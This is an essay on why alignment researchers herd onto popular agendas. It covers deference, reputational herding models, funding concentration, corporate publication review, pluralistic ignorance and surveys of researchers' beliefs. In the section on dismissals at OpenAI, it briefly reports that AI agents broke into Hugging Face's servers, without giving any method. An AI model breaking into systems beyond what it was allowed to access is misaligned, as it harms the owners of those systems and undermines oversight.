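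Researchers could preserve evidence that deference would otherwise hide by reporting their estimates from both before and after hearing others' views. Suppose five researchers each think an agenda has a 40% chance of being useful, then hear a respected colleague put it at 90% and revise their estimates to 70%. If they report only the revised figure, the agenda seems to have six supporters. Reporting both figures would show that it has one strong supporter and five people who were doubtful before they heard the colleague's estimate.

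This works only if the first estimate is independent. A researcher who has spent a year reading the same forum as everyone else may have no independent estimate to report. One commenter on Clarke's post also found that personal and adjusted estimates blur together over time. Training programmes could get better figures by asking fellows to write down their estimates before they meet their mentors, though these would still reflect what the fellows had read.

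Some researchers already follow part of this advice. A commenter on *Broad timelines* put the chance of fully automated AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and added that deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen this forecast much. Readers can therefore see roughly how much of the forecast is the commenter's own. There seems to be no published trial of whether such habits change what alignment researchers believe or work on.

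Naming sources could also backfire. *Dangers of deference* warns that the problems get worse when people choose whom to defer to based on whom others defer to. If everyone names the same three people, a newcomer may realize that there are only three independent opinions, or may start deferring to those people too.

Disclosing deference also cannot replace an assessment that nobody has made. Twenty people who openly defer to Yudkowsky about decision theory are all still working on decision theory, so Benson-Tilsen was too optimistic to suggest that being open about it would be enough to avoid the failure he described. Disclosure would make the missing assessment easier to notice, but someone would still have to do it. As he recognises, investigating a question may not be worth the effort for any one researcher, even when the whole group would benefit from the answer. A funder who discovers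 that an agenda's twenty supporters are relying on one person's judgement could pay someone else to check it.

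## Reputation and career reasons to follow the crowd

A researcher may join a popular agenda that she privately considers unpromising, because employers and funders judge her partly by whether her choices match other researchers'. This is called reputational herding, and it happens because being wrong alone harms a career more than being wrong with others. Unlike a follower in an information cascade, she joins even though she thinks the evidence as a whole is against the agenda.

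*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) introduced the idea to explain why managers copy each other's investments. It showed that a manager who cares about her standing in the labour market can sensibly ignore good private information, even though this is wasteful for everyone else.

### Being wrong together

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple version of the model that carries over to research agendas. An agenda is equally likely to be promising or unpromising. Two researchers, Ann and Bob, are each equally likely to be able or not, and neither knows which. An able researcher's private signal about the agenda is right, say, 80% of the time, while anyone else's is right half the time. If Ann and Bob are both able, they always get the same signal, because able people see parts of the same truth, so an event nobody could have predicted misleads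 them both.

Ann chooses first, and Bob sees her choice before making his own. Later everyone learns whether the agenda was promising, and a judge, such as a funder, reassesses how likely Ann and Bob each are to be able. They care only about that assessment. Ann does best by following her signal, because a correct choice makes her look able.

Suppose Ann stays out and Bob's signal is favourable. Their signals cancel out, so Bob thinks the agenda is 50% likely to be promising. The table gives the judge's estimate of the chance that Bob is able, if she assumes both followed their own signals.

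| Bob's choice and the outcome | Able researchers make the same errors | Everyone's errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ann, both right | 65% | 62% |
| Agrees with Ann, both wrong | 46% | 29% |
| Disagrees with Ann, Bob right | 53% | 62% |
| Disagrees with Ann, Bob wrong | 13% | 29% |
| Average if Bob copies Ann | 56% | 45% |
| Average if Bob follows his own signal | 33% | 45% |

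As an example of how these figures are calculated, suppose errors are shared and Bob disagrees and is right. The judge knows that Ann and Bob aren't both able, because their signals would then have matched. The probability that only Bob is able and the signals came out this way is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.1. The equivalent probabilities are 0.025 for only Ann being able and 0.0625 for neither. These three add up to 0.1875, so the probability that Bob is able is 0.1/0.1875, or 53%.

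When able researchers tend to make the same errors, being wrong alongside Ann does little harm to Bob's reputation, but being wrong alone is disastrous for it. He therefore stays out, against his own signal. A judge who understands his incentives will expect this and learn nothing from his choice, so her estimate of the chance that he is able stays at 50%. Bob still copies Ann because, if he dissented, the judge would infer that his signal differed from Ann's, and her estimate would fall to 33% on average.

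This kind of herd can be much harder to break than a cascade, which even a weak public test can end. With these numbers, Bob would join alone only if he were at least 88% sure that Ann was wrong. If a published result raised his confidence in the agenda to 80%, he would still stay out.

### Whether researchers must share their errors

If everyone's errors are independent, Bob's expected reputation is 45% whichever choice he makes, so he has no reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that reputational herding requires able people's errors to be at least partly correlated.

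*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the original paper, showed that this conclusion holds only in a special case, which here is when everyone initially thinks the agenda is exactly 50% likely to be promising. Suppose they start at 60% instead. Ann joins, and Bob's unfavourable signal cancels hers out, so he is back at 60%. Joining now gives him an expected reputation of 48%, compared with 42% for staying out. He joins because the judge will probably see that he was right.

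Bob's decision to join harms the field if an agenda is worth joining only when it is at least two thirds likely to be promising. On his evidence the probability is lower than that, so he should work on something else. If enough such researchers choose one after another, they always end up herding, as in a cascade, even if their errors are unrelated. Shared errors strengthen the incentive to follow the crowd, because people who are wrong together can share the blame.

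Able alignment researchers probably share some errors. Many of them expect future AI systems to resemble today's, for instance by reasoning in text that people can read. If developers switched to systems that reason in some other form, many good researchers' methods would become obsolete at the same time. Nobody would think much worse of any one of them, because so many others had made the same mistake, but a researcher who was alone in pursuing a strange theory that failed would not have that excuse.

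### Reasons to stand out

Bob copies partly because he doesn't know whether he is able. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) found that managers who know enough about their own ability "anti-herd", meaning they go against their predecessors. In the example with shared errors, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that a researcher gains by dissenting if she has private reason to think she is more than 67% likely to be able. If errors are independent, the threshold is 55%. The judge knows that the people who disagree are the confident ones, and so treats dissent as a sign of ability. Some less able people then contradict their predecessors just to look confident, which also wastes evidence.

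Reputation can distort what people say about an agenda as well as which one they join. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied experts who want to seem well informed. For example, if the field expects a new monitoring method to catch 40% of deceptive answers, and a researcher's own equally reliable test suggests 60%, her honest forecast is 50%. But a judge who hears 50% can work out that her test result was 60%, and she expects the true figure to be nearer 50%, which would make her test look poor. If she forecasts 45% instead, the judge will infer that her result was 50%, so she shades her forecast towards what everyone already believed. Once judges expect this shading, they can learn from a forecast which direction her evidence pointed but not how strong it was.

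The opposite happens in a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins. A forecaster who is right about something surprising shares the prize with few others, so everyone gives too much weight to private evidence. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the reputation and contest motives and found that people conform if reputation matters more to them and exaggerate if winning does. They report honestly only if the motives balance. The studies of real forecasters that Ottaviani and Sørensen cited in 2006 found exaggeration, which counts against assuming that experts with careers to protect always herd.

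Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the right answer was more uncertain, because there was less of a settled opinion to conform to. If this applies to research, we should expect people to be franker about a new agenda than about an established one.

### Career stage

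Theories differ on whether the young or the old should conform. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who wants to appear to learn quickly. At first she exaggerates her own information, because bold moves suggest that she knows something. Later she becomes too conservative, because changing course would suggest that she had been wrong.

Evidence from finance mostly suggests that career concerns push younger professionals to follow the crowd. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 fund managers in the early 1990s. Among young managers with equal returns, those whose investments differed a lot from those of similar funds were more likely to lose their jobs. Poor returns also sharply raised a young manager's risk of dismissal, while very good returns lowered it little more than good returns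 did. Young managers accordingly held more conventional portfolios than older ones. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts' forecasts strayed further from the consensus than younger analysts' forecasts and tended to be published earlier.

Age may not be the cause. Analysts who last for decades are probably better than average and have had time to find that out, and Avery and Chevalier's model predicts that people who know they are able will dissent. A study summarised by the CFA Institute (2019) found that the tenth of mutual funds that herded most earned 2.28% a year less than the tenth that herded least. This also fits the idea that able people deviate, but copying may be a bad way to invest whatever the manager's ability.

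Security probably matters more than age in alignment, as does whether someone is competing for a place or trying to keep one.

| Position | Reasons to conform | Reasons to deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant to a selective fellowship | Must interest a mentor who already has an agenda | A merely adequate application fails just as a bad one does |
| Fellow or grantee with months of funding | Needs a result and a reference soon | Has no earlier position to defend |
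| Researcher with a secure job | May be reluctant to abandon a public commitment | Can survive a failed project and knows her own ability better |

Secure researchers are therefore the most likely source of new agendas, but Prendergast and Stole's model suggests that they may also be slow to leave old ones. Although she isn't following anyone, a senior researcher who sticks with her own agenda can keep others working on it, because newcomers need mentors and take her staying as a good sign.

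### Judges who rarely learn the answer

In these models, the judge eventually finds out who was right, but a funder deciding on a renewal next spring won't know by then whether an agenda will make very capable AI safer.

Copying Ann becomes more attractive to Bob if the judge in the earlier example never learns whether the agenda was promising, because she can then assess him only by whether he agreed with Ann. With shared errors, she would think him 60% likely to be able if he agreed and 33% if he didn't. With independent errors, agreeing would still help him, by 54% to 45%, because able people tend to agree even when they reason separately. Bob now has a reason to copy in the one case where he had been indifferent.

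Real judges can also read a researcher's proof, run her code, or see how she responds to an objection, and so learn about her ability without knowing whether her agenda will work. A mathematician working on an obscure agenda can still impress an interpretability researcher. But judging unfamiliar work takes time and background knowledge, so people outside the popular agendas have fewer readers who can vouch for them. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for the research team Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than assessing a stranger.

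### Short grants and mentors' interests

Short grants can favour popular agendas even if judges are fair. Suppose a project on a popular agenda has an 80% chance of producing a presentable result within six months. A project on an unusual agenda has a 40% chance, but its result would be worth three times as much to the field. If the popular project's result is worth 1, the unusual project has the higher expected value, at 1.2 compared with 0.8. But a researcher who needs a presentable result within six months will choose the popular project, because it doubles her chance of having one.

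If she had two years and could make four independent attempts, her chance of at least one result would be almost 100% on the popular agenda and 87% on the unusual one. Many researchers would accept the lower chance for a more valuable result.

Renewal at MATS is less precarious than in this example, since most fellows who apply for its funded extension get it. There doesn't seem to be a public breakdown by agenda, so it is unclear whether fellows with unusual agendas are less likely to get it.

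Mentors also choose applicants who care about the mentors' research, which is sensible, since an uninterested fellow is unlikely to do well. This gives applicants a reason to develop, or at least display, an interest in the topics the available mentors work on. An applicant who expresses enthusiasm for a popular agenda to get a place may later find it awkward to voice doubts about that agenda.

### A few large funders

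Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the biggest funder in AI safety "by far". Manifund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient's transformative AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026. Coefficient is allocating $1 billion in 2026 to catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications, so being known to its staff matters.

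Most of this money has come from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to TNW, they provided the vast majority of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014.

An unusual agenda is less likely to find a backer when there are few funders. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one funder and about 65% with ten. Having more funders helps less if they consult the same advisers or watch each other's grants.

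Coefficient Giving itself argues for a more diverse set of funders. Many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, and it has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts to help. Some grantees succeed, such as FAR.AI, which obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. An independent researcher with one small grant can't spread her funding across several sources.

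Much more philanthropic funding may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates, according to TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion, though only part of it would go to AI safety. There would be more donors, but their wealth would depend on the value of two AI companies. Researchers whose agendas those companies' staff respect might get funding easily, while critics of the companies might not.

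Concentrated funding can reduce herding as well as cause it. A funder who sees the whole field can notice a gap and pay someone to fill it, whereas ten small funders might each back the same safe choice. MATS used central control in this way when it decided to reduce interpretability's share of its programme. But a dominant funder's mistakes can affect the whole field, and researchers may guess at its preferences and propose only what they think it wants.

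### What companies let researchers publish

Employers can influence which projects researchers choose without telling anyone what to work on. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not rigour. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because they saw little point in working on something they didn't expect to be able to publish.

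Unpublished work does little for a researcher's reputation outside the company, so the review made some topics a bad career choice whatever their scientific value. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If so, the published record understates the evidence for some concerns, and outsiders who use it to choose a research agenda will underestimate them too.

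These are recollections of people who left, and practice varies over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively insulated from commercial pressure but thought staying insulated would probably be harder now. The account also describes researchers avoiding a topic because they expect the same reviewers to block it, which is different from copying each other.

### Unusual research in biomedicine

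There is better data on how unusual work affects careers in science as a whole than in alignment research. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and recorded which chemicals appeared together in each. A pair could repeat a link from earlier papers, join two known chemicals for the first time, or include a chemical new to the literature.

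From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier ones, 12.4% were new pairings, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, even though the number of untried pairings grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times.

| Most novel link in the paper | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a conventional project |
|---|---|---|
| Only links already known | 8.38 | 100% of the conventional rate |
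| A new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| A new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

The last column shows how often a project must lead to a publication for its expected citations to equal those of a conventional project. If conventional projects succeed 80% of the time, those with a new link must succeed 61% of the time and those with a new chemical 52%. Foster and colleagues doubted that novel projects succeed that often, so a scientist who wanted only citations would probably do conventional work. They couldn't check the success rates, because failed projects leave no paper. Citations to novel work also varied more, so even published novel work had a greater risk of being ignored.

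Scientists still took more risks than citations alone would justify. Foster and colleagues think the hope of exceptional recognition explains this. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published more new links than scientists in general, as had the scientists who wrote the most cited papers.

The study shows that conventional work can be the safer career choice, but it doesn't show that scientists copied each other. Many untried pairs of chemicals are surely not worth studying, and scientists may return to a known pair because it matters in a disease. In UChicago Medicine's account of the research, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans proposed funding people independently of their projects, so that each could balance safe and risky work. For alignment, this suggests longer grants to individuals, which would let a researcher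 fail at one agenda without losing her income.

### Evidence on alignment careers

Direct evidence about alignment careers is sparse and consists mostly of individual accounts, such as the former OpenAI employee's. Programme statistics show where fellows go but not whether an unusual agenda harmed their prospects. A study like Chevalier and Ellison's could test this. It would compare MATS alumni whose early work was rated equally good by assessors who hadn't been told which agendas were popular, and check whether those on rarer agendas were less likely to have a research job three years later. If they were just as likely to have one, reputational herding would be a poor explanation for crowding in alignment.

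A penalty for dissent would also have to outweigh the rewards for dissenting. Someone who starts an agenda that later succeeds gets credit for it, chooses its problems, and may lead a team. The hundredth person to join gets little of this credit. On a crowded agenda, another team is also more likely to publish the same result first. Some donors look for neglected work, and an applicant who knows this has less reason to fear pursuing an unpopular agenda. The small theory agendas show that researchers can work outside the popular areas, but they don't show how many others tried and gave up.

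Credit for originality goes mainly to people who can keep working long enough to establish an agenda. A fellow with six months of funding is unlikely to do that before she next needs a job, so the prospect of such credit may do little to change her choice of what to work on. She can get some credit for distinctive work within an agenda that her judges already understand, such as a new technique for a familiar problem. Competition for credit can therefore produce a lot of novelty within popular agendas while leaving few people to work on anything else.

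## Why private doubts go unspoken

A researcher who hides her doubts to protect her career also withholds evidence from her colleagues. If many researchers hide their doubts, each may wrongly think that the others have none. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep people on an agenda that most of them would question if they knew what the others thought.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes one of the earliest findings on the subject, which Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most white fraternity members at an American university voted to keep racial minorities out, though they said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting them. The students who favoured admission wrongly believed they were a minority.

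### Hidden doubt and its lookalikes

Silence about a popular agenda can have several explanations. Suppose Ruth is on a team of 20 people who all work on one agenda, and she and 11 colleagues doubt it will make AI safer.

If Ruth says nothing and guesses that only two colleagues share her doubts, and the other doubters guess much the same, the team is in pluralistic ignorance. An accurate anonymous poll would surprise them all. Miller stresses that people in this state are confidently wrong about what their group thinks, rather than unsure. Ruth's bad guess alone wouldn't be enough, because pluralistic ignorance requires many people to err in the same direction.

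Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly expressing a different preference from the one a person would express without social pressure, according to the definition quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. Ruth does this if she tells a visiting funder that the agenda is the most promising in the field, whether she thinks she is the only doubter or knows about the other 11.

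Ruth may instead know exactly who has doubts, because she has talked to her colleagues over lunch. They all keep quiet in public because their manager invented the agenda. This is self-censorship by people who know what their colleagues think. The team would learn nothing new from a poll, but newcomers and funders would, since they hear no criticism.

Ruth might give the agenda a 50% chance of working, say so when asked, and correctly believe that most of her colleagues are equally unsure. Nobody is hiding anything in that case, and she may stay because she sees no better option. But if everyone is unsure and each person thinks the others are certain, that is pluralistic ignorance. This may be its most likely form in alignment, where the evidence about most agendas is too weak to justify much confidence either way.

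The remedy depends on why people stay silent. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that people falsify preferences mainly because of what they expect others to punish or reward, while pluralistic ignorance rests on false beliefs about what others do. Accurate figures would help a team whose members are wrong about one another, but they wouldn't make Ruth's manager more tolerant. The two problems often occur together. Kuran argued that support for Communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed suddenly because many people had been hiding their dislike of the system, and stopped once they realised how many others were hiding it too.

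### How doubters misread each other

A confused student in a lecture often keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, but assumes the other silent students understand. Miller and McFarland found the same pattern in a 1987 experiment. Some participants were confused by an assignment but too embarrassed to ask the experimenter about it. They thought the others hadn't asked because those participants understood it.

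People also overestimate how clearly their behaviour shows what they feel, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Managers, for example, overestimate how clearly they convey negative feedback, but not positive feedback. A researcher who asks a speaker whether a method will scale may think she has raised a serious objection, while the audience hears polite interest. She may then leave believing that everyone heard her doubts and nobody shared them.

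In a field too large for everyone to know each other, the most vocal people can distort impressions of what others believe. Students at Vassar College in the early 1970s thought their peers were more liberal than they really were. The psychologist who studied them attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. An agenda's keenest supporters probably write about it more than its lukewarm ones, so a newcomer who judges opinion from forum posts could overestimate enthusiasm for the agenda.

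A few prolific critics could cause the opposite error, making a research agenda seem less trusted than it is. People in many countries similarly underestimate how much others worry about climate change, partly because the media give so much attention to those who deny it.

### What students thought about drinking

The best-known research on pluralistic ignorance is a set of four studies, reported by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993, comparing college students' own attitudes to drinking with their estimates of their peers' attitudes. In all four, students believed they were more uncomfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was. In a representative sample, students' own average discomfort should match that of the average student, so a consistent gap suggests that students misjudged how their peers felt.

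People can underestimate how common doubt is and still show the common tendency to think that others agree with them. Suppose 60% of a field doubts an agenda, but the doubters guess that 30% do and the believers guess 10%. Each group's guess leans towards its own view, but both guesses are far too low.

Prentice and Miller's second study found that students saw the same difference between themselves and their friends, so the error wasn't limited to strangers. The third followed students over a semester and found that men's attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly believed was the norm, while women's did not. In the fourth, students who thought their attitudes differed more from their peers' also tended to feel more alienated from campus life, even though the difference was imaginary.

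The change in the men's attitudes is particularly relevant to research because a doubter who gradually adopts the opinion she wrongly attributes to everyone else no longer has a doubt to report. A later survey would find sincere agreement with no new evidence behind it. Kuran similarly argued that people who keep expressing a preference they don't hold sometimes come to hold it.

The comparison with research is limited because a student who wants to fit in has little reason to investigate whether heavy drinking is a good idea, while a researcher has arguments to check and may spend years on them. Some students may also have exaggerated their discomfort to seem responsible, which would produce part of the gap between the discomfort they reported and the discomfort they attributed to others, even if nobody misjudged anyone else.

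### Putting pressure on others to agree

Pluralistic ignorance can be fragile, since one person who speaks up may show the others that they aren't alone. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) proposed that it might last because people who only pretend to support a norm fear being found out, so they criticise doubters to look sincere. In one of their examples, someone who can't follow a celebrated but obscure scholar may dismiss the scholar's critics as shallow, which makes the next confused reader more afraid to admit it.

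They tested the idea in a simulation of 1,000 people, each with eight neighbours. Five were true believers, who always followed the norm and pressured others to follow it if too few of their neighbours did. The other 995 privately opposed it, with the strength of their convictions spread evenly from just above 0 to 0.38. The pressure on an opponent is the number of neighbours pushing for the norm minus the number pushing against it, divided by eight. If the pressure exceeds her conviction, she goes along with the norm. If it exceeds her conviction by more than 0.125, the equivalent of one extra neighbour, she also starts pushing others to follow it.

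If three of an opponent's eight neighbours are true believers pushing for the norm, and nobody is pushing against it, the pressure on her is 0.375. At that pressure, she joins in if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of opponents, and then adds to the pressure on her own neighbours. Once four neighbours are pushing, nearly 99% of opponents join in.

The outcome depended on who could see whom. When everyone could see everyone else, the five believers had no effect. They also failed when people saw only their neighbours and the believers lived far apart. But when the believers lived next to each other, nearly everyone ended up following the norm and pressing others to follow it, and the believers could stop pressing. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents didn't prevent this. Connections between distant neighbourhoods made the norm less likely to spread.

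If the model is right, feigned enthusiasm for an agenda could take over one office or fellowship cohort more easily than a whole field whose members read each other's objections online. But the simulation shows only that this can happen, not that it does. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that proving a norm's supporters are pretending may be nearly impossible.

### Ten doubters and one changed threshold

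Whether doubts become public can depend on a single person. Suppose ten researchers doubt an agenda, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must voice their doubts before she will. Someone with a threshold of zero will speak first, and someone with a threshold of four waits until four others have spoken.

| Thresholds of the ten doubters | Number who speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
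| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In the top row, the person with a threshold of zero speaks, which is enough for the person with a threshold of one to speak too. The third person then joins them, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the most outspoken researcher becomes slightly more cautious and waits for one other person to speak first, nobody speaks. If she stays outspoken but the next person waits for two others instead of one, she is the only one who speaks.

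The ten researchers have the same doubts in every row, and their average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Yet an observer who counted critics would conclude that the agenda was either very controversial or hardly controversial, depending on the row. In either quiet row, one critique from outside the group would be enough to make everyone speak.

Kuran's theory suggests that people with a threshold of zero, who speak before anyone else does, might be those who care unusually strongly about sincerity. In his account, people get satisfaction from expressing their real preferences, but doing so also affects their reputations. Each person who joins the first speakers reduces the risk to reputation for the rest, until there is a tipping point.

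The ten people in this example might wait to speak even if they knew all about each other's doubts. But their silence misleads newcomers, who can't tell whether the ten are doubters or supporters.

Even when each critique is enough to prompt the next doubter to write, criticism may spread slowly. If each critique takes three months to write and each doubter starts only when her threshold is reached, the tenth critique in the top row appears after two and a half years. If one doubter leaves the field before writing her critique, everyone with a higher threshold stays silent.

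### Reasons to keep quiet in alignment

A researcher who publishes a critique of an agenda has to spend months assessing it and then answer replies from people who know the subject better. She could have spent that time on her own research, and most of the critique's benefit goes to others.

She may also offend someone she depends on. In such a small field, the person whose agenda she criticises could easily be her mentor, her next employer or someone her funder consults. Even if most would welcome the criticism, she may not know which ones, so saying nothing is safer.

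Failed experiments are harder to publish, partly because they have so many possible explanations. Suppose ten teams try a method on different models, and it works for three of them. If only those three publish, readers see three successes and no failures. The other seven teams may each read those papers, decide that they made a mistake, and leave their evidence against the method unreported.

Researchers may mistrust their understanding more generally. Wentworth (2023), in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (a LARP is a live-action role-playing game), argues that most people who feel like impostors are right. He contrasts the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who has an idea of which questions matter and what stands in the way, with the median machine learning researcher, who adjusts a model without much idea why anything works.

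Wentworth thinks the real harm comes from expecting people to pretend. People assume that someone with a degree understands her field, so she keeps up appearances, and only the minority who do understand it can tell she is pretending. She then finds it hard to admit ignorance and learn. He advises people who are still building their understanding to say so.

If he is right, researchers will avoid basic questions such as how an agenda's results would make a more capable system safer. Asking can reveal a gap in the theory of change, or it can reveal that the person asking hasn't done the reading. A newcomer who can't follow the argument can't easily tell which it would be.

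Commenters disputed how well the argument describes machine learning. One had seen many well-motivated papers at a major conference, and thought researchers often have theories but sensibly trust experiments more. The commenter cited two training methods, of which the less principled one works better. Wentworth answered that he had meant only the median researcher, and guessed that 10–20% have deep models. He based his view mainly on an overall impression from years of talking to people in the field. If his argument is right, many unspoken doubts are poorly informed, and the field loses less by not hearing them.

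### The dismissals at OpenAI

Fear of an employer can also keep people quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details publicly.

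Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR.

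Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The IT department had failed to revoke Wang's access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three fired OpenAI employees feared that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, because nobody could tell what the company would still allow. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeatedly denied punishing them for being outspoken. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that OpenAI also responded with an internal memo, so staff may know more than outsiders. Constantin's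 *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reported that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

These accounts don't settle who is right. Even justified dismissals could make people more cautious if they didn't know which conduct had broken the rules. But the letter expresses a fear about former colleagues and doesn't measure any change in what they said. It also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which shows that many staff had recently been willing to take a position together. Joint petitions can help people with high thresholds, because nobody has to speak alone.

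The dispute is more about candour within a company and contact with outside evaluators than about the choice of agendas. Neither side suggests that the three lost their jobs for doubting a popular agenda. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a position paper in favour of one, monitoring models' written reasoning. If a company became less open, outsiders might no longer hear which methods had failed on its most advanced models, and this could still affect which agendas they choose.

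### Criticism that people do voice

Alignment researchers often criticise popular agendas in public, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of speaking. Critics of sparse coding have published their objections, for example, and Wei Dai's and Wentworth's criticisms of the field and its leaders scored well on LessWrong. The forum's moderators also featured a post in which Wentworth told many of his readers that they were probably right to feel like impostors.

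Such criticism makes pluralistic ignorance about the best-known agendas less likely, because anyone who doubts them can easily find others who do. It also shows newcomers that dissent can earn respect, which may lower their thresholds for voicing doubts.

But the people who voice doubts are not a random sample of those who have them. Dai and Wentworth already had long records in the community when they wrote, so their reception is a poor guide to what would happen to a fellow who criticised her mentor's agenda. It is also safer to say that the field in general works on the wrong problems than to say that a colleague's project has failed. Doubts are most likely to stay hidden when they concern one team's work, because an insider would have to criticise people she knows, and few outsiders understand the work well enough to criticise it.

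## What surveys show about hidden doubts

Researchers can test for pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they believe and then what they think their colleagues believe (their second-order beliefs). If people anonymously admit to far more doubt than they think their colleagues have, they are misreading one another.

### How to read the gap

Suppose a survey asks everyone who works on one agenda whether they doubt it will make AI safer, and whether they think their colleagues doubt it. Which explanation of herding fits depends on both answers, and on how sure people are about their colleagues' views.

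| Share who doubt the agenda | Average guess at that share | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20%, and most people feel sure | Pluralistic ignorance |
| 60% | 45%, and most people say they are guessing | People don't know what their colleagues think |
| 60% | 60% | People know about the doubts and stay for other reasons |
| 15% | 15% | Most people sincerely believe in the agenda |

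The last row would not rule out herding, because people in an information cascade also sincerely believe they have made the best choice.

A gap between the two answers is weak evidence by itself, because people misjudge each other on most subjects. *Misperceptions About Others* (Yang and Bursztyn, 2022) pooled 434 measurements of what people think about others and found widespread errors. People who are unsure also tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) explains Americans' inflated estimates of the size of minority groups this way.

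Someone who has no idea what her colleagues think and answers "half" will look badly mistaken if the true figure is 90%. Carlson and Hill, in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, point out that the usual survey questions can't distinguish this uncertainty from a firm but false belief. They had people state their beliefs as probabilities and paid them small sums for accuracy.

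### What language researchers thought of their own field

The best example of the method in a neighbouring field comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer systems that handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from May and June 2022, aimed at people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 were in this target group, which is about 5% of the group.

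Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of the target group would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 40–60%. The actual figures below leave out people who didn't take a side.

| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
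| Researchers should draw more on other sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Most recent work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
| Most recent work on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 35% | 42% |
| Most recent work on model architectures is on the wrong track | 38% | 37% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |

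Researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and scaling. They also underestimated how many colleagues doubted the value of most published work. This roughly fits pluralistic ignorance, and it appeared in a technical field whose members constantly read and review each other's papers.

Guessing towards 50% explains part of the error. If everyone guessed halfway between the true figure and 50%, they would guess 69% for the benchmark statement and about 34% for the scaling statement. That accounts for most of the error about benchmarks but only about half the error about scaling.

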